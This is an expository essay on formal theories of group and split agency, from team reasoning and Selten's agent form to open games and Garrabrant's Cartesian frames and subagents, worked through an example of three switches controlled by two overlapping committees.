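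In the theories of team reasoning that the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed from the 1990s, individuals still make the choices, but each asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the others will do?" Each person works out which combination of strategies is best for the group, then does their own part of it. In the matching game, the best combination is (1, 1, 1), so Ann, Bo and Cy each set their switch to 1. Ordinary reasoning about best replies can leave them at (0, 0, 0).

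Team reasoning does give the group an aim, a ranking of the possible worlds that may differ from every member's. Sugden and Bacharach differ on when people reason this way. Sugden emphasises assurance that the other members are doing the same. Bacharach thinks it depends on how a person sees the situation, and someone who doesn't think of the group as "we" won't ask "What should we do?"

Bacharach also allowed for unreliable teams. Suppose that each of the three people reasons as a team member with probability ω, independently of the others, and otherwise leaves their switch at 0. If the team's plan is to set 1, a member's expected utility is

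2ω³ + (1 − ω)³,

because the switches match at 1 only if all three follow the plan, and at 0 only if none of them does. If the plan is to set 0, the utility is certain to be 1. Aiming for 1 is better only if ω is above about 0.79. With less reliable members, even a team reasoner should choose 0.

Membership of two teams is a harder problem. Suppose that Bo belongs to both P and Q, and that P does best with both its switches at 0 while Q does best with both at 1. If Bo asks "what should we do?" as a member of P, he should set his switch to 0, but if he asks it as a member of Q, he should set it to 1. Both answers are correctly reasoned, so Bo needs something beyond team reasoning to settle which "we" he means.

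In Bacharach's more general model, each person acts for one team at a time, and there can be uncertainty about which team it is. If Bo acts for P, while Ann and Cy act for their own committees, the result is (0, 0, 1). If he acts for Q, the result is (0, 1, 1). Either way, one committee acts without its shared member, much as in Pauly's construction. The three could instead reason as one large team that weighs the aims of P against those of Q, but that team would be another group, and somebody would have to decide the weights.

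### One person as several players

A modeller can also divide one person into several agents. In the mid-1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change over time in predictable ways. Someone may decide in January to save a bonus that arrives in December, and then in December prefer to spend it. A person who foresees this in January can sensibly either remove the later choice, for example by asking the employer to pay the bonus straight into a pension, or pick the best of the plans that the later self will carry out. Later economists treated this as a game between successive selves, each with its own preferences.

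Reinhard Selten's agent form, from 1975, divides a player more finely than Strotz's selves do. In a game where players move in sequence, it gives each player a separate agent for every situation that the player can tell apart from the others. These agents choose separately, but they all have the player's utility function, so unlike Strotz's selves, they agree about what they want.

For example, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes a worker who decides whether to go to university and a hiring algorithm that decides whether to offer the worker a job. The worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy, but the algorithm can see only whether they went to university. The original game has two players. Its agent form has four, because the hard-working and lazy versions of the worker choose separately, as do the versions of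 the algorithm that face a graduate and a non-graduate. The paper defines such games so that each decision belongs to exactly one player. Splitting the players preserves this, so no two agents in the agent form share a decision.

Splitting a player can change the prediction even if the parts agree about everything. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, compare two games with the same three decisions, each between left and right. In one game, three players make one decision each, and the first and third always receive the same reward. Everyone choosing left is an equilibrium. In the other game, one player makes both the first and the third decision. Choosing left every time is then not an equilibrium, because this player can gain by changing both decisions to right. The separate first and third players would gain too, but neither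 can make both changes. They are stuck for the same reason that Ann, Bo and Cy are stuck at (0, 0, 0).

### Who controls which decision

Capucci and colleagues use the comparison to motivate a framework in which the modeller can change who makes a decision without rebuilding the game. Open games assemble large games from smaller ones. Earlier versions had no explicit players. Open games *with agency* add players and separate them from the *arena*, which contains the rules that turn strategies into moves and rewards. Each player has a *selection function*, which takes the reward for every available strategy and returns the strategies that the player is willing to choose. For an ordinary player, these are the ones with the highest reward.

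With the arena fixed, the modeller can *regroup* the players. A function r assigns each old player to a new one, and a new player's strategies are all the combinations of strategies of the old players assigned to it. If r sends Ann and Bo to P and leaves Cy alone, P gets 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. A different function leaves Ann alone and sends Bo and Cy to Q. Both regroupings start from the same arena and the same old players, so we can trace Bo's switch into P in one and into Q in the other. This improves on writing a separate normal-form game for each committee, which left those connections out.

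But a function sends each old player to exactly one new player, so a single regrouping can send Bo to P or to Q but not to both. A new player, however, need not receive any old player. Capucci and colleagues call a new player who receives no one a dummy. It has exactly one strategy and takes no part in the game, like the secretary without a say.

Regrouping is a special case of a more general operation, in which any rule may convert the new players' strategies into strategies for the old ones. Under such a rule, P and Q could each submit a setting for Bo's switch. But the rule has to produce a single setting, so it needs a way to resolve disagreements. In Capucci and colleagues' example, players vote on which game to play, and a default option applies when there is no majority. A default for Bo's switch would bring back the earlier problem that at least one committee no longer controls it.

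The same operation can also copy one choice into several places, as when a player who can't tell two situations apart makes a single choice that applies in both. In a talk on the paper, Capucci and colleagues describe agency as "non-local" because decisions far apart in a game's structure can belong to one player. Representing the committees requires the reverse, a single decision that belongs to two players.

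The modeller also has to supply the group's aims. After regrouping, P receives two rewards, Ann's and Bo's, and the modeller must decide how P values the pair. Adding them up is reasonable for a coalition that shares its profits, but the arena doesn't require it. Capucci and colleagues recommend choosing the selection functions last, because a group's selection function is not just a combination of its members' selection functions. In the matching game, for example, three separate maximisers can stay at (0, 0, 0), but a single player who controls all three switches would never stay there.

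## Cartesian frames: many divisions of one world

Unlike open games with agency, Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames does not start from one list of players. The modeller starts with a set of worlds and may divide it between an agent and an environment in many ways, without having to pick one as correct. Garrabrant set the theory out in twelve posts in October and November 2020, and his 2021 paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presents part of it to philosophers.

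A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where

- A is the set of the agent's options;
- E is the set of the environment's options;
- · is a function that gives a world a · e in W for every a in A and every e in E.

A finite frame can be drawn as a matrix, with A as the rows, E as the columns and worlds in the cells. This is the table used in decision theory, without the probabilities or utilities. The word "Cartesian" alludes both to the Cartesian product A × E and to Descartes, because each frame formally separates the agent from everything else, as he separated the soul from the body. Another frame over the same worlds can separate the agent from everything else differently.

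A two-player game in normal form has a similar matrix, but its cells usually hold pairs of utilities. To turn a frame into a game, the modeller adds a utility function for each side and replaces every world with its two utilities. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes this construction and calls it "a bit weird" to give an environment a utility function. More importantly, a game has one fixed set of players, while any number of frames can share the same W.

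Each member of A is an option, a way the agent can choose to be. Garrabrant avoids calling these options "actions". An option may be a complete policy for a year, with rules for what to do in each circumstance.

### Frames for the three switches

Ann, Bo and the two committees each have a frame over the same eight worlds. In the tables, 010 is short for the world (0, 1, 0), with the settings in the order Ann, Bo, Cy.

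| Ann's frame | Bo 0, Cy 0 | Bo 0, Cy 1 | Bo 1, Cy 0 | Bo 1, Cy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann 0** | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |
| **Ann 1** | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

| Bo's frame | Ann 0, Cy 0 | Ann 0, Cy 1 | Ann 1, Cy 0 | Ann 1, Cy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bo 0** | 000 | 001 | 100 | 101 |
| **Bo 1** | 010 | 011 | 110 | 111 |

| P's frame | Cy 0 | Cy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann 0, Bo 0** | 000 | 001 |
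| **Ann 0, Bo 1** | 010 | 011 |
| **Ann 1, Bo 0** | 100 | 101 |
| **Ann 1, Bo 1** | 110 | 111 |

| Q's frame | Ann 0 | Ann 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bo 0, Cy 0** | 000 | 100 |
| **Bo 0, Cy 1** | 001 | 101 |
| **Bo 1, Cy 0** | 010 | 110 |
| **Bo 1, Cy 1** | 011 | 111 |

The frame for all three people together has eight rows, one for each world, and a single column, because their choices fully determine the world.

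Bo is the agent in his own frame, part of the environment in Ann's, and part of the agent in the frames for P and Q. No frame has both committees as agents choosing at once, so the contradictions between P and Q don't arise. But this also means that we can learn how the committees are related only by comparing two frames. The row labels don't help, because A is formally only a set, and nothing in P's option (0, 1) records that the 1 is Bo's. Separate normal-form games for P and Q had the same problem. To solve it, the theory needs ways to get from one frame to another.

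The simplest is to swap the two sides. The *dual* of C = (A, E, ·) is C* = (E, A, ⋆), with e ⋆ a = a · e, so its matrix is the original with rows and columns exchanged. The dual of Ann's frame is Q's frame, since Q consists of everyone except Ann. Likewise, the dual of P's frame is Cy's. The dual of the frame for all three people has one row and eight columns, so its agent has no choice to make.

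Every definition for agents therefore has a mirror image for environments, though the mirror image may not mean much. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised the theory for his *Alignment Newsletter*, illustrates this with a deliberately unnatural frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. The definition allows a modeller to treat the atmosphere as an agent, and the theory offers no test for which parts of the world should be treated this way.

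### Morphisms, or putting one agent in another's place

A *morphism* from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function g maps C's agent to D's agent, and h maps D's environment to C's. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway and then discovers a third road, through the countryside. The "worlds" in this example are numbers that measure how much she likes each outcome.

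| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Country road (new)** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her old frame, C, lacks the bottom row. To get a morphism from C to the new frame, D, let g send each old road to itself and let h send each kind of weather to itself. The condition is then six equations, one for each old road in each kind of weather, and all six hold. For example, both sides equal 7 for the seaside road in the sun. There is no morphism from D to C, because it would have to match the country road with an old road that gives a 6, and none does.

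It makes sense for h to go backward if we read a morphism as an interface that lets C's agent play in D's position. The agent picks an option a, and g converts it into an option for D's agent. The agent now faces D's environment, so h has to convert each of D's circumstances into one that C's agent can deal with. The equation requires a, paired with the converted circumstance, to give the same world as g(a) paired with the original one.

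One morphism from Bo's frame to P's fixes Ann's switch at 0. Its map g sends Bo's setting b to P's option (0, b), and its map h sends Cy's setting c to the circumstance in which Ann is at 0 and Cy is at c. Both sides of the equation then give the world (0, b, c). The only other morphism between these frames fixes Ann's switch at 1. Fixing Cy's switch instead gives morphisms from Bo's frame to Q's. There is no morphism from P's frame to Q's. P's option sets Ann's switch, but in Q's frame the environment sets it, so for some choices the two sides of the equation would give different settings for her switch. By the same argument with Cy in place of Ann, there is no morphism from Q's frame to P's.

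So morphisms place Bo below both committees but do not rank the committees against each other. This is encouraging, but a morphism compares only what two agents can do, and the definition of a subagent requires more.

### Frames that differ only in duplicates

If the driver's table listed "highway, left lane" and "highway, right lane" as separate options, and both rows were 5, 5, 5, the extra row would make no difference to the model. Two rows of a frame are duplicates if they give the same world in every column, and two columns are duplicates if they give the same world in every row. Merging all duplicates produces the frame's *biextensional collapse*. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are the same apart from the names of the options. Garrabrant and colleagues mostly treat equivalent frames as interchangeable.

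Under this notion of sameness, two different people can have the same frame. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a big red button, and the only two worlds are "pressed" (by anyone) and "not pressed", so Alice's matrix and Bob's are identical. A frame describes a position that someone can occupy, and Alice and Bob occupy the same kind of position. Their frames would differ if the worlds also specified who pressed the button.

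### Coarser worlds

The detail in a frame thus affects which agents it can tell apart. To reduce the detail, the modeller chooses a function p from the detailed worlds W to a smaller set V of coarse worlds, and replaces each world w in the matrix with p(w). The options stay the same. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with someone who may ask for chocolate or not. What this person gets depends on which snacks are available:

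| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **Don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two columns are the same. Now suppose that the coarse worlds record only enjoyment, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row becomes 2, 2, 2, 2. Merging the duplicate columns leaves a smaller frame:

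| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **Don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

The coarser frame leaves out the kind of fruit because it made no difference to which coarse world results. A utility function coarsens worlds in the same way, which is why a frame with utilities in place of worlds looks like part of a game.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with Savage's problem of small worlds. Savage wanted to know what guarantees that the best act in a simplified table would still be best in a fuller one. Frames make the relation between the tables explicit, but they don't guarantee this. Going from a coarse world to a detailed one is also harder than the reverse, since "2" could mean an orange or an apple. The theory lets the environment choose which detailed world fills in the coarse one.

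Erasing Bo's setting from the worlds, which made the overlap of P and Q trivial, is also a coarsening. P's options (0, 0) and (0, 1) become duplicates, as do (1, 0) and (1, 1), so P's frame collapses to two rows and two columns. Ann's frame collapses to the same one, so at this level of description committee P is indistinguishable from Ann. Committee Q is likewise indistinguishable from Cy. Bo's frame collapses to a single row because his choice no longer affects which world results.

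### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Let S be any set of worlds, for example all those in which a certain person carries an umbrella. The agent of a frame

- can *ensure* S if at least one row lies entirely inside S;
- can *prevent* S if at least one row lies entirely outside S;
- can *control* S if it can do both.

Ensuring is close to what an effectivity function describes for a coalition, but it applies to any frame, whether or not the frame's agent is a group of players.

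Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses an example with four possible worlds: it is rainy or sunny, and the agent carries an umbrella or doesn't. If the agent decides without knowing the weather, it has only two options, which are to always carry the umbrella or never carry it. If it can look outside first, it can also choose to carry the umbrella only in rain or only in sun.

| | Rain | Sun |
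|---|---|---|
| **Always** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **Never** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| **Only in rain** | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| **Only in sun** | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

The four worlds form 16 sets, counting the empty one. The agent that can't look outside can ensure seven of them: the two rows of its matrix, the four sets of three worlds, and the set of all four. It controls only two of these, "umbrella" and "no umbrella". It can ensure "umbrella or rain", for instance, by carrying the umbrella, but it can't prevent it, because it may rain.

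Looking outside adds two more sets to those the agent controls, "the umbrella matches the weather" and its opposite. The theory allows us equally well to treat "always" and "never" as the basic choices and build the other two from them as rules, or to start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite" and build "always" and "never" from those.

Control is demanding because an agent controls a set of worlds only if it can both ensure and prevent that set. Garrabrant adds a circumstance in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, along with a fifth world for that outcome. The meteor world appears in every row, so the agent can't prevent any set that contains it or ensure any set that doesn't. The agent therefore controls nothing, though it can still ensure "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella".

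Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that if there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, then D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. Suppose C's agent can ensure S by choosing option a, so that every world in a's row is in S. For any circumstance f in D, the world g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which is in a's row and so in S. D's agent can therefore ensure S by choosing g(a). D's agent can also prevent and control everything that C's agent can.

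The converse fails. Suppose one person guesses a coin toss and another has a friend guess for them, and the only worlds are "right" and "wrong". Neither person can ensure a right guess or a wrong one. But there is no morphism from the first person's frame to the second's, because h would have to map the case where the friend guesses right to a toss that makes both "heads" and "tails" the right guess. So morphisms give a finer comparison than lists of what each agent can ensure.

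In the switches example, P and Q both control whether Bo's switch is at 1. Two players in a normal-form game could not both have full control of the same switch, but here each committee controls it in its own frame, where everyone outside the committee is the environment.

### Observing

The agent can *observe* S if it can make its behaviour depend on S in every possible way. More exactly, for any two options a₀ and a₁, there must be an option a that acts like a₀ in S and like a₁ outside it. That is, for every circumstance e,

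- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

The agent that can look outside can observe rain, because for any choice of what to do in the rain and what to do in the sun, one of its four options combines the two. An agent that cannot look outside has no option that acts like "always" in the rain and like "never" in the sun.

The next table compares the two earlier cases with two more, a bystander and an agent that chooses both the umbrella and the weather. Its counts of observable sets include the empty set and the set of all worlds, which every agent can observe.

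| Agent | Sets it controls, of 16 | Sets it observes, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander with one option | 0 | 16 |
| Chooses the umbrella without looking outside | 2 | 2 |
| Looks outside, then chooses the umbrella | 4 | 4 |
| Chooses the umbrella and the weather | 14 | 2 |

In this theory, observation concerns only what an agent's choices can depend on, not senses or information. The bystander therefore counts as observing everything and the all-powerful agent as observing nothing of interest, strange as that sounds. The bystander has a single option, so "do a₀ in S and a₁ otherwise" is always that same option, and the condition holds trivially.

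None of the four agents controls anything that it observes, and the same is true of any agent whose environment has at least one option. Suppose that an agent both controls and observes S, and let e be any option of the environment. Since the agent can prevent S, it has an option a₀ for which a₀ · e is outside S. Since it can ensure S, it has an option a₁ for which a₁ · e is inside S. Since it can observe S, it has an option a that acts like a₀ in S and like a₁ outside S. If a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent cannot both control and observe S.

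Intuitively, an agent that could both observe and control whether it carries an umbrella could resolve to carry one exactly when it isn't carrying one. Garrabrant sees the result as a hint of how time might enter the theory, because what an agent can observe seems to come before what it controls. Frames have no built-in notion of time, and the last of his twelve posts develops one from this idea.

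The proof also shows that the environment must determine anything the agent observes, since no column can be partly inside S and partly outside. Shah says he hadn't come across this idea before. Being determined by the environment isn't enough to make something observable, though, because the environment also determines the weather for the agent that can't look outside.

An agent can lose observations by gaining options. Someone whose only option is to carry an umbrella trivially "observes" the rain. If they gain the option of leaving the umbrella at home, they no longer observe the rain unless they can also look outside. Coarsening the worlds can add observations. If the worlds record only the weather, always carrying the umbrella and never carrying it become duplicate options, and an agent that never looked outside can now observe rain. I think "observes" is best treated as a technical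 term here, at least for agents with few distinct options.

When an agent can observe S, the modeller can also split it in two. One part chooses what to do if the world will be in S, and the other chooses what to do if it won't. The agent that looks outside splits into a rainy-day agent and a sunny-day agent with two options each, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combined options. Selten's agent form divides a player in much the same way, except that the modeller writes the situations into the game, while in a Cartesian frame they follow from the pattern of worlds in the matrix.

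### Chu spaces and a deleted claim

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians already knew and study mostly through category theory. Chu spaces generalise matrices and several kinds of algebraic structure. The morphisms, the dual and the operations for combining two frames all come from this earlier work, and the operations closely resemble the connectives of linear logic. Garrabrant interpreted the rows as an agent's options and asked the questions about control, observation and subagents that this interpretation suggests.

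The computer scientist Ramana Kumar began formalising the theory in higher-order logic (HOL), a language in which a theorem prover can check every step of a proof. To do this, he had to restrict which sets could serve as agents. If any set could, then every set of frames could be the agent of some further frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames. Cantor's theorem rules this out if the frames form a set. Kumar suggested using only finite frames, and Garrabrant, who had mostly been imagining finite ones anyway, thought little would be lost.

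Kumar also found a mistake in Garrabrant's claim that an agent who can choose which of two games to play controls only what it could control in one game or the other. In Kumar's counterexample, the agent can ensure world x but not world y in one game, and y but not x in the other, so it controls nothing in either. Once it can choose the game, it can ensure either world. Garrabrant deleted the claim, thought that nothing else depended on it, and blamed the mistake on "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs".

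### Options without aims or beliefs

The theory covers what agents could do, and leaves out what they want, believe or will do. Garrabrant presents this as a deliberate first step, and says that utilities and facts about behaviour could perhaps be added later. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work, and expect utilities to be easier to add. Without both probabilities and utilities, a frame can't be used to state even the ordinary claim that an agent maximises expected utility. In the matching game, the frame for all three people includes the option (1, 1, 1), but nothing in it marks that option as better than (0, 0, 0).

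The theory also assumes free choice. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", and frames take this power as given. As Shah points out, frames therefore don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws, under which only one option ever happens. They describe agency as it appears to someone who is deciding.

For a group, the assumption also idealises the members as always able to agree and act together. If Ann and Bo can't, some of the four rows in P's frame may not be real options for the committee, and the frame can't show which.

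## What makes one agent a subagent of another

Cartesian frames leave out aims and beliefs, but they are enough to define when one agent is inside another. Garrabrant's definition covers two relations that most people would treat as different. A football player is a subagent of the team, and a person who has made a commitment is a subagent of the same person beforehand, since someone who has promised not to drink tonight has fewer options than before the promise. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* makes the "philosophical claim" that we should think of these primarily as one concept, and cites the definition's simplicity as partial support.

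The claim isn't obviously right. A player and a team exist at the same time, but nobody is bound by a promise and not yet bound by it at the same time. Both cases relate a weaker agent to a stronger one, but "weaker" is too vague to define a subagent.

### Three forms of one definition

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds W. Garrabrant writes C ◃ D for "C's agent is a subagent of D's agent" and gives three equivalent definitions.

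The *covering* definition is the easiest to check. Under this definition, C ◃ D if for every circumstance e in E there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a circumstance f in F such that h(f) = e. A morphism lets C's agent play in D's position, so every circumstance C's agent might face has to be one it could meet while playing there. Different circumstances may need different morphisms.

Bo is a subagent of committee P because the two morphisms from Bo's frame to P's together reach all four of Bo's circumstances. The morphism that fixes Ann's switch at 0 reaches two of them, and the one that fixes it at 1 reaches the other two. No single morphism can reach all four, because P's frame has only two circumstances and the map h sends each of them to just one of Bo's. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore make a slip when they add that the definition amounts to having one morphism whose map h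 reaches every circumstance. That version would exclude ordinary team members.

A morphism from C to D isn't enough either. For example, C could model the agent with an umbrella who may never be born because of a meteor, while D models the same agent without the meteor. There is a morphism from C to D that leaves the umbrella and the weather as they are. But none of the circumstances in D lead to the meteor world, so no morphism from C to D maps any of them to C's meteor column, and C's agent is not a subagent of D's. D's agent can ensure more only because its environment is safer. In general, any world possible for a subagent must also be possible for its superagent.

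The *categorical* definition uses a frame called ⊥, which has one row for each world and a single column, so that its agent simply chooses the world. In the switches example, ⊥ is the frame for all three people together. A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to picking one column e of C, because once the circumstance is e, each option a leads to a definite world a · e. The definition says that C ◃ D if every morphism φ from C to ⊥ factors through D. That is, there are morphisms φ₀ from C to D and φ₁ from D to ⊥ with

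φ = φ₁ ∘ φ₀.

For example, take Bo's column with Ann at 1 and Cy at 0. The matching morphism sends Bo's setting b to the world (1, b, 0). We can do this in two steps. Fixing Ann's switch at 1 takes us from Bo's frame to P's, and fixing Cy's at 0 takes us from P's frame to ⊥. The other three columns work the same way, so every morphism from Bo's frame to ⊥ can go through P's frame. It can also go through Q's if we fix Cy's switch first. P is not a subagent of Q, because there is no morphism from P's frame to Q's.

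The third definition takes its name from *currying*, a way of breaking a function of several inputs into steps. C ◃ D if there is a frame Z = (Y, X, ⋄), whose "worlds" are D's options, such that C is biextensionally equivalent to the frame D°(Z). This frame has options Y, circumstances X × F, and worlds

y ∙ (x, f) = (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

First, y and x determine what D's agent does, and then D's agent and f determine the world. Garrabrant describes C's agent as playing a game "where the stakes are to help decide what D's agent does".

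In the football example, the rows of Z are the player's options, the columns are the ten teammates' combined choices, and each cell is what the team does as a result. With two options per player, Z has 2 rows and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 columns, and its 2,048 cells are the team's options. The frame D then combines the team's option with everything outside the team. If that is only eleven rival players with two options each, the team faces 2,048 circumstances. The player faces 1,024 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million, because each of the player's circumstances includes the teammates' choices as well as the rivals'.

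For Bo and P, Z is much smaller:

| What P does | Ann 0 | Ann 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bo 0** | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **Bo 1** | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Adding Cy's two settings as further circumstances turns this into Bo's own frame, with two rows and four columns.

The three definitions agree. A morphism from D to ⊥ picks a column f of D, and composing it with a morphism (g, h) from C to D picks the column h(f) of C. So "every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D" and "every column e of C equals some h(f)" are the same condition.

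To derive the currying definition from the covering one, let Z have a row for each option a of C and a column for each morphism (g, h) from C to D, with g(a) in the cell where they meet. The column of D°(Z) for (g, h) and f contains the worlds g(a) ⋆ f. By the equation that defines a morphism, these equal a · h(f), so the column is a copy of C's column h(f). The covering definition guarantees that every column of C appears, so D°(Z) is C with some columns repeated. In the other direction, each column x of a given Z defines a morphism from D°(Z) to D, which sends y to y ⋄ x and f to (x, f). Together, these morphisms reach every circumstance (x, f).

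P's options don't record who sets which switch, but the construction lets us recover this information. The columns of Z are the two morphisms from Bo's frame to P's, one for each of Ann's settings, so we can recover Ann's part in the committee by comparing two matrices, even without row or column labels. This depends on the worlds being detailed. If they left out Bo's setting, there would be eight morphisms instead of two, and they would no longer match Ann's options one for one.

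### Fewer options, or fewer members

The general definition has two special cases, which correspond to the promise and the team. C is an *additive* subagent of D, written C ◃₊ D, if C is D with some rows deleted, ignoring duplicates. The formal version, called the *committing* definition, asks for sets X, Y and Z, with X a subset of Y, and a function f from Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Z, ⋄) and D ≃ (Y, Z, ∙),

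where both frames take their worlds from f. Garrabrant and colleagues use the driver again. The driver with only the seaside road and the highway is an additive subagent of the driver who also has the country road. They suggest reading the smaller frame as the result of a commitment never to take the country road, although in their original story she gains that road instead of giving it up. The relation is the same in both cases, because frames don't record which came first. The name "additive" refers to the fact that adding options to the subagent gives back the superagent.

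C is a *multiplicative* subagent of D, written C ◃× D, if D's options split into two parts and C keeps only one of them, leaving the other to the environment. The *externalizing* definition asks for sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Y × Z, ⋄) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z, ∙),

again with all worlds taken from f. For Bo and P, X holds Bo's settings, Y holds Ann's, and Z holds Cy's. Y belongs to the agent in P's frame and to the environment in Bo's. Here the name refers to the product X × Y, since a team's option consists of one option from each part.

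P can lose Ann's switch in either way. If the committee commits to leaving that switch at 0, it has this frame:

| | Cy 0 | Cy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bo 0** | 000 | 001 |
| **Bo 1** | 010 | 011 |

Bo's own frame also has two rows, but four columns, because Ann may set her switch either way. The commitment makes four of the eight worlds impossible, while externalizing Ann keeps all eight possible and makes her part of the environment. A multiplicative subagent always keeps all of its superagent's possible worlds.

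We can also test for multiplicative subagents by comparing environments. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C ◃ D and D's environment, treated as an agent, is a subagent of C's environment. Bo passes this test because P's environment is Cy, Bo's environment is Ann and Cy, and Cy is a subagent of the pair. The driver with two roads fails because, when we treat the weather as the agent, the larger frame contains an outcome worth 6, from the country road, and the smaller one doesn't. So a member's environment contains the team's environment and more, but a commitment does not enlarge the environment in this way.

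Both definitions also give operations that a modeller can apply to a single frame. To commit, the modeller deletes rows. To externalize, the modeller sorts the agent's options into classes and splits the agent into two subagents. One chooses the class, and the other decides in advance which option to take from each class. Suppose we sort P's four options by Ann's setting. The subagent that chooses the class has two options, like Ann. The other has four, including "copy Ann", because it picks a setting for Bo's switch for each setting of Ann's. This subagent differs from the original Bo, who can't see Ann's switch, but both are multiplicative subagents of P. P's frame lists what the committee can do but not how its members coordinate, so we can't tell from the frame whether the committee's second member can see Ann's switch.

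### The decomposition theorem

Some subagents are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. Suppose a group of children decides to play football instead of baseball and then picks a goalkeeper. The decision is a commitment by the group, and the goalkeeper is a member of the committed group. Garrabrant proved that every case has this form:

C₀ ◃ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ ◃× C₂ ◃₊ C₁.

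Every subagent is therefore a multiplicative subagent of an additive one. The proof uses the currying definition, which makes the two special cases easy to recognise. A subagent is additive if we can choose a Z with a single column, so that the subagent's option alone determines what the superagent does. It is multiplicative if we can choose a Z in which every option of the superagent appears.

Suppose C₀ ◃ C₁. Then there is a frame Z over C₁'s options with C₀ ≃ C₁°(Z). Deleting from C₁ the rows for options that never appear in Z gives an additive subagent of C₁, which we call C₂. Every option of C₂ appears in Z, and C₂ has the same environment as C₁, so C₀ ≃ C₂°(Z), which makes C₀ a multiplicative subagent of C₂. Conversely, if C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁, then C₀ ◃ C₁, because both kinds are subagents and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

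For example, let C₁ be the frame for all three people together, and let C₀ be the frame for Bo when Cy's switch is certain to be at 0 and Ann's could be at 0 or 1. C₀ has two rows and two columns, and its worlds are 000, 100, 010 and 110, which are four of the eight options in C₁. Deleting the other four options from C₁ gives C₂, the frame for the group after it has committed to leaving Cy's switch at 0. Moving Ann's choice into the environment then gives C₀.

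The theorem supports Garrabrant's claim more strongly than the brevity of the definition does. Any two relations can be merged by allowing chains of both, even "is a parent of" and "is an employer of", so merging alone doesn't show that two relations are one concept. But with subagents, one link of each kind is always enough, and the merged relation has a short definition of its own that doesn't involve teams or promises. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the theorem to understand an unfamiliar case of subagency by breaking it into the two familiar kinds.

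The merged relation is less useful for studying overlap. Suppose that a fourth road opens, and that the worlds record the weather and which road the driver takes. On Monday she rules out the first road, and on Tuesday she rules out the fourth instead. Monday's driver and Tuesday's driver each have an option that the other lacks, and they share a subagent who chooses between the two middle roads. If "part" just means "subagent", these two drivers overlap nontrivially, just as P and Q do. But they are one person under two alternative promises, not two committees with a member in common.

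It seems better to require the shared part to be a multiplicative subagent of both agents. P and Q pass this test, since Bo is a multiplicative subagent of each. Monday's and Tuesday's drivers fail it, because a multiplicative subagent has the same possible worlds as its superagent, and theirs differ. So the unification works well as mathematics, but anyone checking whether two agents share a member still has to distinguish multiplicative subagents from other subagents.

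### Cake, pie and leaving it to Bob

Two distinct agents can be subagents of each other, although two distinct things usually can't be parts of each other. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* gives an example in which Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice's frame | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose cake** | cake | cake |
| **Choose pie** | pie | pie |
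| **Leave it to Bob** | cake | pie |

If we treat Alice and Bob as one team, then Bob's choice is an internal matter, and the team simply decides between cake and pie. Its frame has two rows and one column:

| The team's frame | |
|---|---|
| **Cake** | cake |
| **Pie** | pie |

Alice is a member of the team and so a subagent of it. If she commits to not leaving the decision to Bob, her frame loses its third row and its two columns become duplicates. Merging the columns gives the team's frame. In terms of frames, the team is therefore equivalent to Alice after a commitment, which makes it a subagent of Alice too. Alice's original frame is still not equivalent to the team's, because it has three different rows.

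This is less paradoxical if we distinguish the two kinds of subagent. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team because she is a member of it. The team is only an additive subagent of Alice, through commitment. The team fails the environment test for multiplicative subagents because nothing in its frame corresponds to leaving the decision to Bob. Alice and the team are subagents of each other only because the general relation includes both kinds.

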